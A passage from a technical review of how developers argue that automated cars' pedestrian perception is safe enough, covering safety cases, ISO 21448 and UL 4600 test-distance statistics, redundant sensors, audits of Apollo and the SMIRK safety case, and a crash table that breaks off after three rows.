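Suppose a detector has the categories car, lorry, motorcycle, cyclist and pedestrian, and a person in a wheelchair is waiting at the kerb. Engineers do not agree on which category this person belongs in. In *Categorization of wheelchairs* (2019), a user of a simulation format from the standards body ASAM asked why the format treated wheelchairs as pedestrians. The user noted that wheelchairs have wheels and can turn much faster than cars but move less flexibly than people on foot, and asked whether the categories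 reflected how something moves or where it normally travels. ASAM closed the request two months later without making a change.

Either label could cause the planner to predict a wheelchair user's movement wrongly. If the detector outputs "pedestrian", the planner may treat the person as able to step back onto the kerb. If it outputs "cyclist", the planner may predict that the person will move off at 4 metres per second and cross a 7-metre road in under two seconds. A wheelchair user moving at 1 metre per second would take seven seconds. The developer could accept "pedestrian" and argue that the planner leaves enough room for slow and unusual movement, or could add a category for wheelchair users.

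A new category needs training examples, and these have been scarce. *X World Accessibility Vision and Autonomy Meet* (2021) reported that people with disabilities were absent from large vision datasets, including those for pedestrian detection. It also warned that a dataset will contain even fewer examples of rare conditions in combination, such as a wheelchair user crossing a junction at night in poor visibility. A mobility aid can also hide part of the body, so a network trained only on people on foot may fail to detect the person at all.

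A person dressed as a dinosaur is clearly a pedestrian, but the network may not classify the image as one. Koopman and Fratrik illustrate their post with a stationary dinosaur figure, an exhibit in Pittsburgh's "Dinosaur Parade". In a camera image, a person in a dinosaur costume might look much the same until they step off the kerb.

One solution is to make the car's response depend less on recognition. The truck developer Aurora applies a generic-object label to sensor data that its system cannot otherwise explain. If these objects move, the system tracks them and predicts their paths without identifying them, and the vehicle approaches unknown objects cautiously. Every detected object then has a category, so coverage is formally complete. But the person at the kerb is not yet moving, and a planner that treats stationary generic objects like street furniture would not slow down. If it slows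 down for all of them, it will also brake for bins and bushes. The safety case would have to show that the developer found an acceptable balance.

The developer could exclude parades from the ODD, but would then need to show, as with snow, that the car can recognise an unannounced parade and stop safely. A city ODD cannot realistically exclude wheelchair users, and calling them an "edge case" is not enough. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* criticises that term when companies use it to play down an embarrassing event, and argues that every such encounter needs an immediate operational response and a later engineering one.

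### An argument that pedestrians are detected well enough

The city car in the low-sun example needed about 33 metres to stop from 50 km/h. A developer might claim that this car detects pedestrians well enough on city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and night. The table divides this claim into six branches, each of which needs its own evidence and faces its own objection.

| Branch | Evidence | Objection to meet |
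|---|---|---|
| The categories cover everyone who walks or uses a mobility aid in the ODD | A list of poses, clothing, aids and activities, checked against recordings from the same streets | The list and the recordings may both omit people who rarely go there |
| The detector reports them while they are more than 33 metres away | Miss rates and ghost rates for each group, by light and weather | An average can hide a group that the detector always misses |
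| The tracker keeps them on the object list | The longest gaps, changes of class and speed errors in recorded approaches | One cause, such as glare, can last for the whole approach |
| The training and test data represent the ODD | Counts for each group, the origin of the images, and a check that test streets differ from training streets | Rare combinations have too few examples to measure |
| The car responds safely to people it cannot classify | Track tests with costumes and mobility aids that the team kept out of training | The team chose these items, so it may have missed stranger ones |
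| The remaining errors cause few enough collisions | A calculation from patterns of misses to crashes | The calculation assumes how pedestrians will behave |

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) describes what a specification should contain for the first two branches. It should list what the system has to perceive about a pedestrian, such as pose, size, movement and activity, and the features that affect how hard these are to perceive, such as lighting, clothing, crowding and how much of the person is hidden. For each scenario, it should set a detection range and limits on uncertainty and timing. A developer who followed this advice could report the miss rate for people in dark clothing at night separately from the rate for everyone else.

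Safety engineers call the objections in the right-hand column defeaters, meaning doubts that could undermine a claim even if the evidence for it is accurate. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth et al., 2025) applies a method to self-driving cars in which developers write defeaters into the safety case and must then answer each one or explicitly accept it as a residual risk.

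To illustrate the objection to the fourth branch, suppose the test recordings include 20 wheelchair users at night and the detector found all of them. At 95% confidence, this result is consistent with a miss rate of up to 14%. The developer could stage several hundred more encounters on a test track, but would then have to argue that staged encounters resemble real ones. The developer could also make the car drive more slowly near crossings at night, which reduces the distance at which it has to detect people. If the developer does neither, the safety case has to state the doubt and argue that the resulting risk is acceptable.

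All six branches have to hold for the top claim to follow, and the developer also has to argue that nothing is missing. This tree has no branch for a camera that fails or a map that shows a crossing in the wrong place, so other parts of the safety case would have to cover those. For the branches about data and training, the developer could use the argument patterns from AMLAS.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

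The tree repeatedly relies on words such as "well enough" and "few enough", and the developer decides what they mean. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), by Koopman and the law professor William Widen, quotes UL 4600's definitions of "safe" as having an acceptable risk as defined by the safety case, and of "acceptable" as sufficient to achieve the overall risk that the safety case determines. The paper acknowledges that these definitions give latitude to whoever writes the safety case, who is responsible for defining what "safe" might mean. UL excludes the question of what risk is acceptable to society from the standard's scope.

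The definitions also concern the vehicle's total risk, and UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the individual risks (prompt element 6.1.1.3.a). A sum can hide how those risks are distributed. If wheelchair users make up 0.2% of the pedestrians a car meets, as in the test set above, the car could endanger them far more than other people and barely raise the total.

One of Koopman's replies to the criticism about thresholds is that developers can choose how to make the vehicle safe but must follow the standard's rules when they explain why it is safe. An assessor can therefore reject an unjustified threshold. This works only if the assessor is willing to challenge the developer, and the standard gives no number that would settle a dispute between them.

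Another reply is that no single threshold would be adequate. In a 2023 presentation, *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman argued that being safer than a human driver is only a starting point, and asked which driver the comparison should use, and when and where. Koopman and Widen list several criteria that a car has to meet at the same time, including lower risk than human drivers in comparable conditions, no negligent driving by the computer, and measures against shifting risk onto vulnerable people. The last criterion would address the problem of the wheelchair users, because a low total risk could no longer make up for the danger to them.

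Koopman (2024) proposed redefining "acceptable" to mean that the vehicle meets all its safety constraints, as shown by a safety case. The current edition of UL 4600 predates this proposal. The change would stop developers from trading one group's safety for another's, but somebody would still have to write the constraints. In a 2023 presentation, Koopman said the most important ethical issue was the governance of deployment, including who decides what is safe enough and on what data.

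ISO/TS 5083, the ISO document on automated driving systems, could supply part of what UL 4600 leaves open. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) proposes using the two together, with UL 4600 providing the safety case and ISO 5083 providing risk criteria, validation metrics and a life cycle with several layers of verification. UL 4600 alone requires only that the developer justify the criterion at the top of the argument. A developer who combined the two documents would have a recognised source for that criterion, but would still have to calculate the tolerable miss rate for the particular car.

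### Can a complete argument still be wrong?

A safety case can address every prompt element, contain evidence for every branch and still reach a false conclusion. Its writers want the vehicle to go on the road, and *Assurance 2.0*, a 2020 manifesto for a stricter kind of safety case, warns that they may interpret evidence to confirm that the system is safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which concerns a different kind of AI system, calls the construction of a safety case an example of motivated reasoning. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that critics say safety cases create a false sense of assurance, because they are very hard to write adequately and to review effectively.

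The safety argument can also come too late to influence the design. Chen and colleagues observe that engineers sometimes write it to document decisions they have already made. If the detector's categories were fixed two years earlier, whoever writes the branch of the argument about them has a strong incentive to find them sufficient.

UL 4600 counters these tendencies with its prompt elements and the independent assessor. The prompt elements include dangers that a team might prefer not to think about, and since 2022 the assessor has had to check whether the technical reasoning is sound. Assurance 2.0 considers competent outside reviewers a good defence but notes that they usually review work only periodically and mostly towards the end. It therefore also recommends that developers search for defeaters throughout the project, and describes a "countercase", a complete argument that the system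 is unsafe. For the city car, the author of a countercase would look for pedestrians whom the detector misses, and might start with the 20 wheelchair users.

Koopman does not promise that conformance prevents crashes, and he told Mobility Engineering that an acceptably safe vehicle has a low but nonzero rate of losses. He encourages companies to hire an outside assessor, although the standard lets them use their own staff. Even an outside assessor may fail to think of an object that is missing from the categories, the prompt elements and the test data. This is one reason the standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that test the safety case's assumptions once the car is in service.

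## How much testing can bound errors that nobody has seen?

Developers cannot analyse an error whose cause nobody has thought of, but they can count how often the car behaves dangerously for any reason. If it drives far enough without doing so, dangerous behaviour from all causes, known and unknown, must be rare. ISO 21448 relies partly on this reasoning in clause 11, which deals with unknown scenarios. The distance required can run to hundreds of millions of miles, so much of the research on validation is about ways to shorten it.

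### From an acceptance criterion to a test distance

An acceptance criterion defines what risk is tolerable, for example one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To test whether a car meets it, developers derive a validation target, such as a distance the car must drive without a fatal crash.

ISO 21448 lists several rationales for the criterion, according to Betschinske and colleagues. The criterion can require the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, no higher than that of a comparable existing system, lower than the risk from human drivers (a "positive risk balance"), or small compared with the natural death rate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (SIFAD), the account of BMW's traffic-jam system, puts one twentieth of that death rate at 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for someone who drives 400 hours a year.

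Suppose that dangerous events occur independently of one another at a constant average rate of *λ* per mile. The probability of driving *d* miles without one is then

P(no event in *d* miles) = e^(−*λd*)

A car that only just violates the criterion should have at most a 5% chance of passing. Setting the probability to 0.05 and solving for the distance gives

*d* = −ln(0.05)/*λ* ≈ 3/*λ*

To show a rate no higher than one event per 100 million miles, the car has to drive about 300 million miles without an event. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applies the same rule to the 2013 US rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and gets 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

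The 95% confidence means that a car that violates the criterion has at most a one in twenty chance of passing the test. The probability that a car that passes meets the criterion is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how good the car was likely to be before the test.

A car that is safe enough can easily fail the test. One that is twice as safe as the criterion has only a 22% chance of driving 300 million miles without an event, and one that is ten times as safe has a 74% chance. If an event occurs, developers can't just keep driving until the average improves, because this would give an unsafe car another chance to pass. A test planned from the start to allow one event needs about 474 million miles. Sequential tests let developers check the results continuously, but Betschinske and colleagues find that these tests shorten the minimum distance at 99% confidence only if developers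 accept a chance of roughly 92% or more of failing a car that is safe enough.

Even a safe car will probably be involved in some deaths over long distances. According to the RAND study, showing that a car is 20% safer than US drivers were in 2013 would take about 5 billion miles of driving. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) estimates that about 43 deaths would be expected over that distance.

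All these figures assume that the event rate stays constant, that the test driving resembles customer driving, and that the software does not change. Three hundred million miles driven in summer provide little evidence about driving in snow. A fleet that covers the same 1,000 miles of road 300,000 times has largely repeated one test, so its results are not independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for this dependence by adding a second unknown to the calculation, the probability that a run fails if the previous one failed.

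### ISO's example of needless emergency braking

Annex C of ISO 21448 applies the method to an emergency braking system that brakes when nothing is in the way, which could cause a car behind to run into it. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the system is allowed to brake needlessly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The 2019 version also had an annex on this example.

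To set a limit on needless braking, developers divide the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. With invented figures, 600 billion kilometres and 100,000 collisions give one collision per 6 million kilometres. A safety factor of two tightens the limit to one needless braking per 12 million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that the car meets this limit, it has to drive about 36 million kilometres without braking needlessly.

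ISO sets no minimum confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues report that the example uses 67%, and that 99% would require 4.6 times the distance. These figures don't quite match, since a factor of 4.6 implies a starting confidence of 63%, at which the required distance is 1/*λ*. At either 63% or 67%, a car that only just violates the limit would have about a one-in-three chance of passing.

The comparison with collisions is cautious, because most needless braking harms nobody. Annex C therefore also shows how to convert a tolerable rate of harm, *A*, into a tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour, *R*:

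*A* = *R* × P(exposed | behaviour) × P(not controllable | exposed) × P(severe | not controllable)

Suppose another car is close behind in 10% of cases of needless braking, its driver fails to react in time in 20% of those cases, and half the resulting collisions cause an injury. Needless braking then causes an injury 1% of the time, so its tolerable rate is 100 times the tolerable injury rate, and the test distance required is one-hundredth as long.

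*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) identifies three problems with this formula. First, the formula leaves out some conditions that the probabilities depend on. For example, the severity of a collision depends on how the car braked as well as on whether the driver behind could react. Second, the formula covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can cause the same harm. Third, ISO's example takes the probabilities from field data, although they may depend on the car being tested. A car built for traffic jams has another vehicle close behind it much more often than an average car.

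They illustrate the missing behaviours with sheets of ice that slide off a lorry. The ice can hit an automated car because the car followed too closely, or because it swerved badly to avoid the ice. A limit on injuries from falling ice has to cover both. Putze and colleagues therefore propose adding up every known combination of a triggering condition *T*, a hazardous behaviour *B* and a hazardous event *E* that leads to the harm *H*:

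P(*H*) ≤ Σ P(*T*) × P(*B* | *T*) × P(*E* | *B*, *T*) × P(*H* | *E*, *B*, *T*)

The sum may count some harm twice, so it is conservative, but only if the list of combinations is complete. The list cannot include a triggering condition that nobody has identified. Each probability also needs its own evidence, or a reason why data from other cars are sufficient. Putze and colleagues note that the main clauses of ISO 21448 don't require any of this, since developers may evaluate risk qualitatively.

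### Counting encounters instead of miles

Most miles don't test whether a car brakes for pedestrians, because no pedestrian is in the way. Annex C therefore lets developers estimate separately how often a situation occurs and how often the car fails in it. ISO took this method from *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020).

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car once every 10,000 miles, and the car is allowed to fail to brake for a pedestrian at most once every 100 million miles. It can then fail in at most one of every 10,000 encounters. The zero-failure rule requires about 30,000 encounters without a failure to show this. If the team also has to estimate how often pedestrians step out, it can split the permitted 5% chance of error between the two estimates, which raises the number to about 37,000.

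Collecting 30,000 such encounters on public roads would still take 300 million miles of driving. The team can drive less only if it gets the encounters elsewhere, such as from a test track, a simulator or recordings made by other cars. It then has to show that those encounters are as difficult as real ones.

A similar approach works for needless braking. The system must first falsely predict a collision and then decide to brake. False predictions may be much more common than needless braking, so a team could measure the rate of false predictions in fewer miles and multiply it by the probability that a false prediction leads to braking. Recordings from an older car can help estimate that probability, but only if false predictions on the old recordings resemble those on the new car.

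### Simulated miles and rare conditions

Developers can accumulate miles more easily in simulation than on the road. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Waymo had by then driven more than 20 million autonomous miles and simulated more than 10 billion. Simulated miles count as evidence about perception only if the simulator reproduces the conditions that make perception fail. For example, if it draws low sun as a bright disc without glare on the lens, a billion simulated miles won't reveal that the car can't see in glare.

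Developers can avoid part of this problem by replaying recorded sensor data through new software. Betschinske and colleagues describe this as common practice when only the software changes. A new camera, or the same camera in a different position, would have recorded different images, and they found no published method that reliably converts the old recordings to match.

A team can also reduce test distance by testing rare conditions more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. If 2% of pedestrian encounters happen in low sun, 1,000 ordinary encounters include only about 20 in low sun. The team could instead collect 500 in low sun and 500 in other conditions, then weight the two miss rates by 2% and 98%. For the detector that missed 40% of pedestrians in low sun and 0.2% otherwise, this gives the overall miss rate of about 1%.

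Importance sampling extends this weighting to many conditions at once, and its result depends on the weights. If low sun actually accounts for 4% of encounters, the true rate is 1.8% and the team has underestimated it by almost half. The team also has to know which conditions to oversample, so the method helps little with causes nobody has identified. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that combined importance sampling with road tests to justify a shorter distance.

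Extreme value analysis uses near misses instead. Engineers measure how close the car came to a collision on many occasions, fit a curve to the closest cases, and extend the curve to estimate how often a collision would occur. In studies of ordinary driving, this gave results consistent with accident statistics and needed far less distance than zero-failure testing. But the method assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. If a detector works well until it meets a kind of object it has never learned, the car may crash without any near misses beforehand.

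Betschinske and colleagues conclude that no method they reviewed can fully replace road testing. They quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, which says that a level 3 system, whose driver may look away, seems to need about as much road testing as the best level 2 systems. Applying the zero-failure rule to a level 3 system in the same way as to a level 2 system would require an infeasible test distance.

### What earlier evidence is worth

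Before road testing begins, a team has usually inspected the design, tested components and driven earlier models. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the road test results. The team expresses its initial belief about the event rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with those results.

The choice of prior can shorten the required distance even if the prior contains no information about the car. A flat prior, which treats all rates alike, again gives 300 million miles for a limit of one event per 100 million miles. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice that statisticians regard as neutral, gives about 192 million miles because it puts more weight on low rates.

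Conservative Bayesian inference, the method in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoids this by requiring assessors to state only what they can defend. Suppose they have confidence *θ* that the car's event rate is at most *ε*, which is a tenth of the permitted rate *p*. The method then assumes the worst that fits this statement, namely that the rate is either exactly *ε* or only just above *p*. After *d* miles without an event, the confidence that the car meets the criterion is at least

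*θ*e^(−*εd*) / [*θ*e^(−*εd*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pd*)]

For a limit of one event per 100 million miles, the car has to drive these distances without an event to reach 95%:

| Initial confidence that the car is ten times safer than required | Distance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327 million miles |
| 70% | 233 million miles |
| 90% | 83 million miles |
| 95% | None |

Earlier evidence therefore saves a lot of driving only if it is already strong. An initial confidence of 90% is hard to justify for a neural network, because there is no accepted way to convert design reviews and dataset checks into such a number. Betschinske and colleagues recommend treating all rates alike until a standard method exists. Conservative Bayesian inference can also require more driving than other methods. If 43 deaths occur during the test, it needs 10 to 20 times as many miles, according to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability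 of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

### Two sensors that share a weakness

Redundant sensors promise the largest savings. Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss one object in 1,000, and the car fails only if both miss the same object. If their misses are independent, this happens once in a million objects:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

A team could demonstrate each channel's miss rate with a few thousand objects, but would need about 3 million to demonstrate the combined rate directly.

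Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a shared cause, such as dense fog, and affect both channels at once. These alone make the car miss one object in 20,000:

0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005

The car now fails about 50 times as often as it would if the channels failed independently. Even if engineers eliminated every miss that the channels don't share, the combined failure rate would hardly change.

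A test can easily fail to reveal the shared misses. Among 10,000 objects, each channel would miss about ten, but the expected number that both miss is 0.5. The team would have a 60% chance of seeing no shared miss, and might then conclude that the channels are independent.

Averaging over different conditions can hide the same problem. Suppose 1% of objects appear in fog, and each channel misses 9% of objects in fog and 0.01% elsewhere. Each channel then misses 0.1% of objects on average. Even if the channels' misses are independent within each kind of weather, both channels miss the same object about once in 12,000 objects, almost always in fog. A team that calculates the risk separately for fog and clear weather will find this problem.

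The lower validation targets that ISO 21448 allows for redundant channels therefore depend on how well developers can support the claim that the channels are independent. Using different types of sensor and training the networks on separate data make that claim more plausible but don't prove it.

### How SIFAD calculates the risk

SIFAD combines several of these methods. It starts from a positive risk balance and divides the tolerable risk among scenarios. In its example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, so the automated car must cause fewer than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ such injuries per hour. Some scenarios need no countermeasure. For example, a tree falling just ahead of the car adds only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, even if the car never reacts.

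A stationary vehicle that sticks out into the car's lane is more serious. The car meets one every 50 hours, and SIFAD assumes that 10% of the resulting collisions are fatal. If the limit for this scenario is one fatal crash in a billion hours, the car can fail to react in at most one of every 2 million encounters. Demonstrating this directly would take about 2 million successful trials.

The car therefore has separate camera, radar and lidar channels, and it brakes if at least two of them detect the obstacle. The team stages the scenario 1,000 times on a test track. One channel never misses the obstacle, another misses it once and the third misses it twice. SIFAD estimates each miss rate as (misses + 1)/(trials + 2), so even a channel with no misses gets a nonzero rate. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two channels miss the same obstacle is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A team that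 tested the whole car as a black box would need about 100,000 trials without a failure to obtain the same estimate.

The 1,000 trials still don't show that the car is safe enough, because 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ is about 22 times the permitted failure probability. By the same formula, each channel would have to complete about 2,450 trials without a miss to meet the target. The estimate is also an average over plausible miss rates, not an upper limit. For the channel that never failed, the estimated miss rate is about 0.1%, while the zero-failure rule gives a 95% upper limit of 0.3%.

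SIFAD then drops the assumption that all uncertainties are independent. Engineers vary conditions on a test track to find out which ones affect the sensors. In an example with simulated data, 100 trials that changed one condition at a time failed to show that the obstacle's orientation mattered. Another 96 trials, which combined the conditions systematically, showed that it did. The engineers enter the influences they find into a Bayesian network and draw random situations from it. The network can represent, for example, that rain both shortens the detection distance and lengthens the braking distance.

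In 100,000 simulated encounters with the protruding vehicle, the probability of a severe or fatal injury was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The hourly figure for this scenario alone was about seven times the limit for the whole system. The main cause was the car's speed, so the team limited how much faster it may drive than traffic in the next lane.

The example shows how a calculation can find a design problem before anyone gets hurt, but it offers less support for the final risk figure. The simulation result's margin of about ±19% covers only the randomness of the simulation, not errors in the model. The figures are also illustrative, so outsiders cannot use them to judge BMW's actual car. SIFAD acknowledges that no known method can guarantee a complete list of hazardous scenarios, and the calculated risk leaves out any scenario missing from the list.

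### A thousand rare causes

Two cars can have the same rate of dangerous events but very different prospects of improvement. Suppose one car has a single weakness that causes a dangerous event once in a million miles, and another has 1,000 weaknesses that each cause a dangerous event once in a billion miles. Both cars average one dangerous event per million miles.

After a million miles, each team will probably have seen about one event. Fixing its cause makes the car with a single weakness safe, but reduces the other car's risk by only 0.1%. The second team would have to drive about 690 million miles to find half of its car's weaknesses.

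The zero-failure rule works for both cars because it puts an upper bound on the total error rate without requiring anyone to know the causes. A team can also estimate the risk from causes it hasn't seen yet by using the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method based on the number of causes that have appeared exactly once. If 100 million miles reveal 40 causes of dangerous errors, and 30 of them appeared only once, unseen causes will probably produce about 30 dangerous errors per 100 million miles. This again assumes that future driving resembles the test, so it can't account for a new kind of vehicle that appears next year.

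### When retraining resets the count

When a team finds a weakness, it will usually retrain the network. Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free miles then restarts at zero, because test miles support a reliability claim only for the version that drove them, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* points out. A company that updated its software every six weeks would need about 12,000 cars driving day and night at 25 mph to cover 300 million miles with each version.

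Retraining can change a network's response to images unrelated to the fix, and engineers cannot check for this by reading the new parameters. Still, discarding all the earlier evidence seems excessive if the update changed little. The team can replay old recordings through the new network and look for new errors, but this covers only the situations in the recordings. It can also use the old record as prior evidence, but then it has to justify its confidence that the new version is at least as good. Researchers are still working on such arguments. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites earlier work on inferring an improved vehicle's safety from safe operation before the change.

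Updates also undermine the assumption that events are independent. Koopman and Widen (2024) warn in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdraws it. A power cut that disables traffic lights could likewise affect hundreds of cars at once. A long record without crashes may provide little evidence about the risk of such events.

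### Is average risk the right criterion?

The distances calculated so far all bound an average rate, usually for comparison with human drivers. Koopman and Widen treat this comparison as only one of several criteria and consider the human figure hard to define. They give one death per 74 million miles for the United States and one per 192 million for the United Kingdom. Demonstrating these rates under the zero-failure rule would require about 220 million and 575 million miles. Within Pennsylvania, the death rate differs about fivefold between the safest and most dangerous road types. A robotaxi that drives in good weather on quiet streets should not get credit for being safer than an average that includes snow, country roads and drunk drivers.

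An average can also hide the source of an improvement. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars with 10% fewer deaths than the general fleet, entirely because they all have automatic emergency braking. Switching on the automated driver makes these cars more dangerous, but they are still safer than the general fleet because it includes older cars without the braking system.

Their main objection is about who gets hurt. In one hypothetical case, automated cars halve the number of deaths, but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. This outcome would satisfy both a positive risk balance and SIFAD's criterion, because both limit only the total risk.

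The argument for using the average is that it counts every death equally. If automated cars would halve the number of deaths, delaying them would also cause deaths, although Koopman and Widen doubt that this justifies putting people at greater risk in the short term. Limits for individual groups would also require much more evidence. To show at 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 wheelchair users, a team needs about 3,000 encounters with them and no misses. If wheelchair users make up 0.2% of pedestrians, the team would need 1.5 million pedestrian encounters in ordinary driving to reach 3,000 with wheelchair users, so it would have to stage most of them.

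ISO 21448 already goes beyond the average. Clause 7, as quoted by Putze and colleagues, requires that there be "no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users". This would rule out the school-bus case once the developer knew about it. The standard's main protection against an unnoticed danger to one group is still the limit on total risk.

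## What have audits and crashes shown about these arguments?

Companies rarely publish their perception software with the evidence that it is safe, so outsiders can seldom check a complete argument. Researchers have instead audited open-source driving software and written their own safety case. Crash investigations add evidence from real driving, because they can reconstruct what a car's sensors and planner recorded in the last seconds before a crash.

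### An audit of Apollo

Apollo is an open-source driving system led by the Chinese company Baidu. In 2023, researchers published a study of whether the design of its perception software was safe enough for a Dutch highway. Their working documents, *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022), cover version 7.0 and a 3.4-kilometre stretch of the A270. The researchers described the ODD, rated the hazards and used fault trees to translate safety goals for the car into goals for its components. They then wrote 58 safety requirements and searched Apollo's published material for design decisions that met each one.

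An audit of Apollo found that it met 38 requirements and failed 20. It met every requirement on conventional software but failed most of those on machine learning.

A fulfilled requirement shows that the design includes a suitable measure, but not that the measure works on the road. A failed requirement doesn't prove that the measure is missing, since Baidu may keep unpublished records of its training data. The 20 failures are therefore best read as gaps in Apollo's public material.

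*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) classified more than 2,500 disengagements that companies reported to California for 2021, cases in which the software or the test driver ended automated driving. Functional insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements as faults did. The ratio may be too high, because Fu and colleagues counted a fault only if the company clearly reported one, and many reports are vague.

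They then ran Apollo 5.0, Autoware.Auto and openpilot, which have all driven real cars, through 11 simulated drives at one junction. A script steered the car, so the experiment tested what each system perceived and predicted but not how it drove. The systems produced 42 wrong outputs, of which 23 were missed objects. Openpilot missed 17 of these, but its developers built it for motorways and it used only a camera.

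Apollo performed best, but in one drive it did not detect a fast cyclist until the cyclist had crossed the car's path. Autoware had detected the same cyclist at the edge of the junction. The argument for redundant channels depends on such differences, but eleven drives in clear weather cannot show how often all the channels would miss the same object.

### A safety case that anyone can check

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of a pedestrian emergency brake, along with its code and data. The safety case follows a draft of ISO 21448 and the AMLAS method. The brake, called SMIRK, exists only in a simulator. When its radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the monitor, rejects images unlike the training data so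 that the car does not brake for objects such as traffic cones.

The ODD is very easy. It is limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The safety case still needed 34 documents and other items of evidence.

The table compares three of the requirements with the results on the final test data.

| Requirement | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
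|---|---|---|
| At most 1 false report per 1,000 images, within 80 m | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| At most 7% of pedestrians missed, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |

The detector alone produced too many false reports. The monitor cut them from 330 to 23 within 80 metres, but it also rejected real pedestrians, raising misses from 210 to 2,972. The complete system then exceeded the limit on repeated misses. Borg and colleagues recorded a pass because their test allowed repeated misses in 3% of sequences, but the requirement allows them in only 1%. Neither version meets all the requirements as written.

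The averages also don't show who was missed. All 2,762 additional misses happened within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved a road worker, the only adult man in the test data. The training data contained three people in casual or business clothes, so the monitor probably rejected the worker's clothing as unfamiliar. The simulator ran the same scenarios for each of the three people in the test data, so roughly 29,000 images within 50 metres show the worker. SMIRK missed him in nearly 9% of these, which exceeds the 7% limit, and another requirement is that it recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.

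Accepting more misses in return for fewer false reports may still be reasonable for SMIRK. According to the team's hazard analysis, a driver can usually brake for a pedestrian the system misses but cannot counteract sudden, unnecessary braking. Developers of a driverless car would need a different argument, because there would be no driver to brake when the system misses a pedestrian.

SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian and prevented 23 collisions. In one of the other two drives, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s.

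All this evidence comes from the same simulator that produced the training images. The simulator had eight human figures, and five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, represented everything else on the road. A network that can tell a person from a cube may still mistake a poster of a person for a pedestrian. But outsiders can find the problems with the road worker and the 3% limit only because the team published its results in detail.

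### Two analyses without a tested network

The hands-off motorway function analysed by Abbaspour and colleagues shows how a safety team could overlook a perception component before testing begins. They rate the hazard of activating the function on the wrong road as S2 for severity (severe injuries), E2 for exposure (a rare situation) and C2 for controllability (most drivers can cope). ISO 26262 rates this combination QM, so the component needs no automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). If the situation were common (E4), the same hazard would be rated ASIL B, the second-lowest of four levels.

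ISO 21448 doesn't use exposure at this step, so developers have to assess the residual risk however rare the situation is. A QM rating therefore doesn't establish that the risk is acceptable under ISO 21448. This conclusion follows from the rules of the two standards, and Abbaspour and colleagues do not test a network.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* starts from five limitations of the networks: poor performance on unfamiliar data, heavy demand for computing power, opaque reasoning, physically implausible outputs and sensitivity to small changes in the input. For each one, the paper derives an accident it could cause and an attack that could exploit it. For example, a slow network could make the car brake late, and an attacker could slow the network further with flickering lights. The paper finds that poor performance on unfamiliar data and sensitivity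 to small changes are the most serious limitations.

The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement, not on incident data. In their comparison of standards, UL 4600 addresses all five limitations and ISO 21448 addresses three. A developer can use the comparison to find guidance, but a standard can address a limitation without improving any network. The paper also focuses on the network, while some of the best-documented crashes depended on what conventional code did with a network's output.

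### Five cases in SOTIF's terms

The table describes four crashes and one group of crashes as chains of causes. The entries for Tesla are incomplete because the investigators have not published their findings.

| Event | Triggering condition | Insufficiency | Wrong output | Planner's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, March 2018 | A woman pushes a bicycle across a dark road, away from any crossing | The design does not consider such pedestrians, and the tracker discards an object's history when its class changes | Changing classes and wrong predicted paths | Keeps going, then delays braking by one second |
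| Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023 | Another car throws a pedestrian into the car's path | The car cannot recognise that a person is trapped underneath | A side collision, with no pedestrian | Pulls over |
| Waymo, Phoenix, December 2023 | A tow truck pulls a pickup backwards and at an angle | The prediction software cannot handle this combination | A wrong predicted path | Drives into the pickup |
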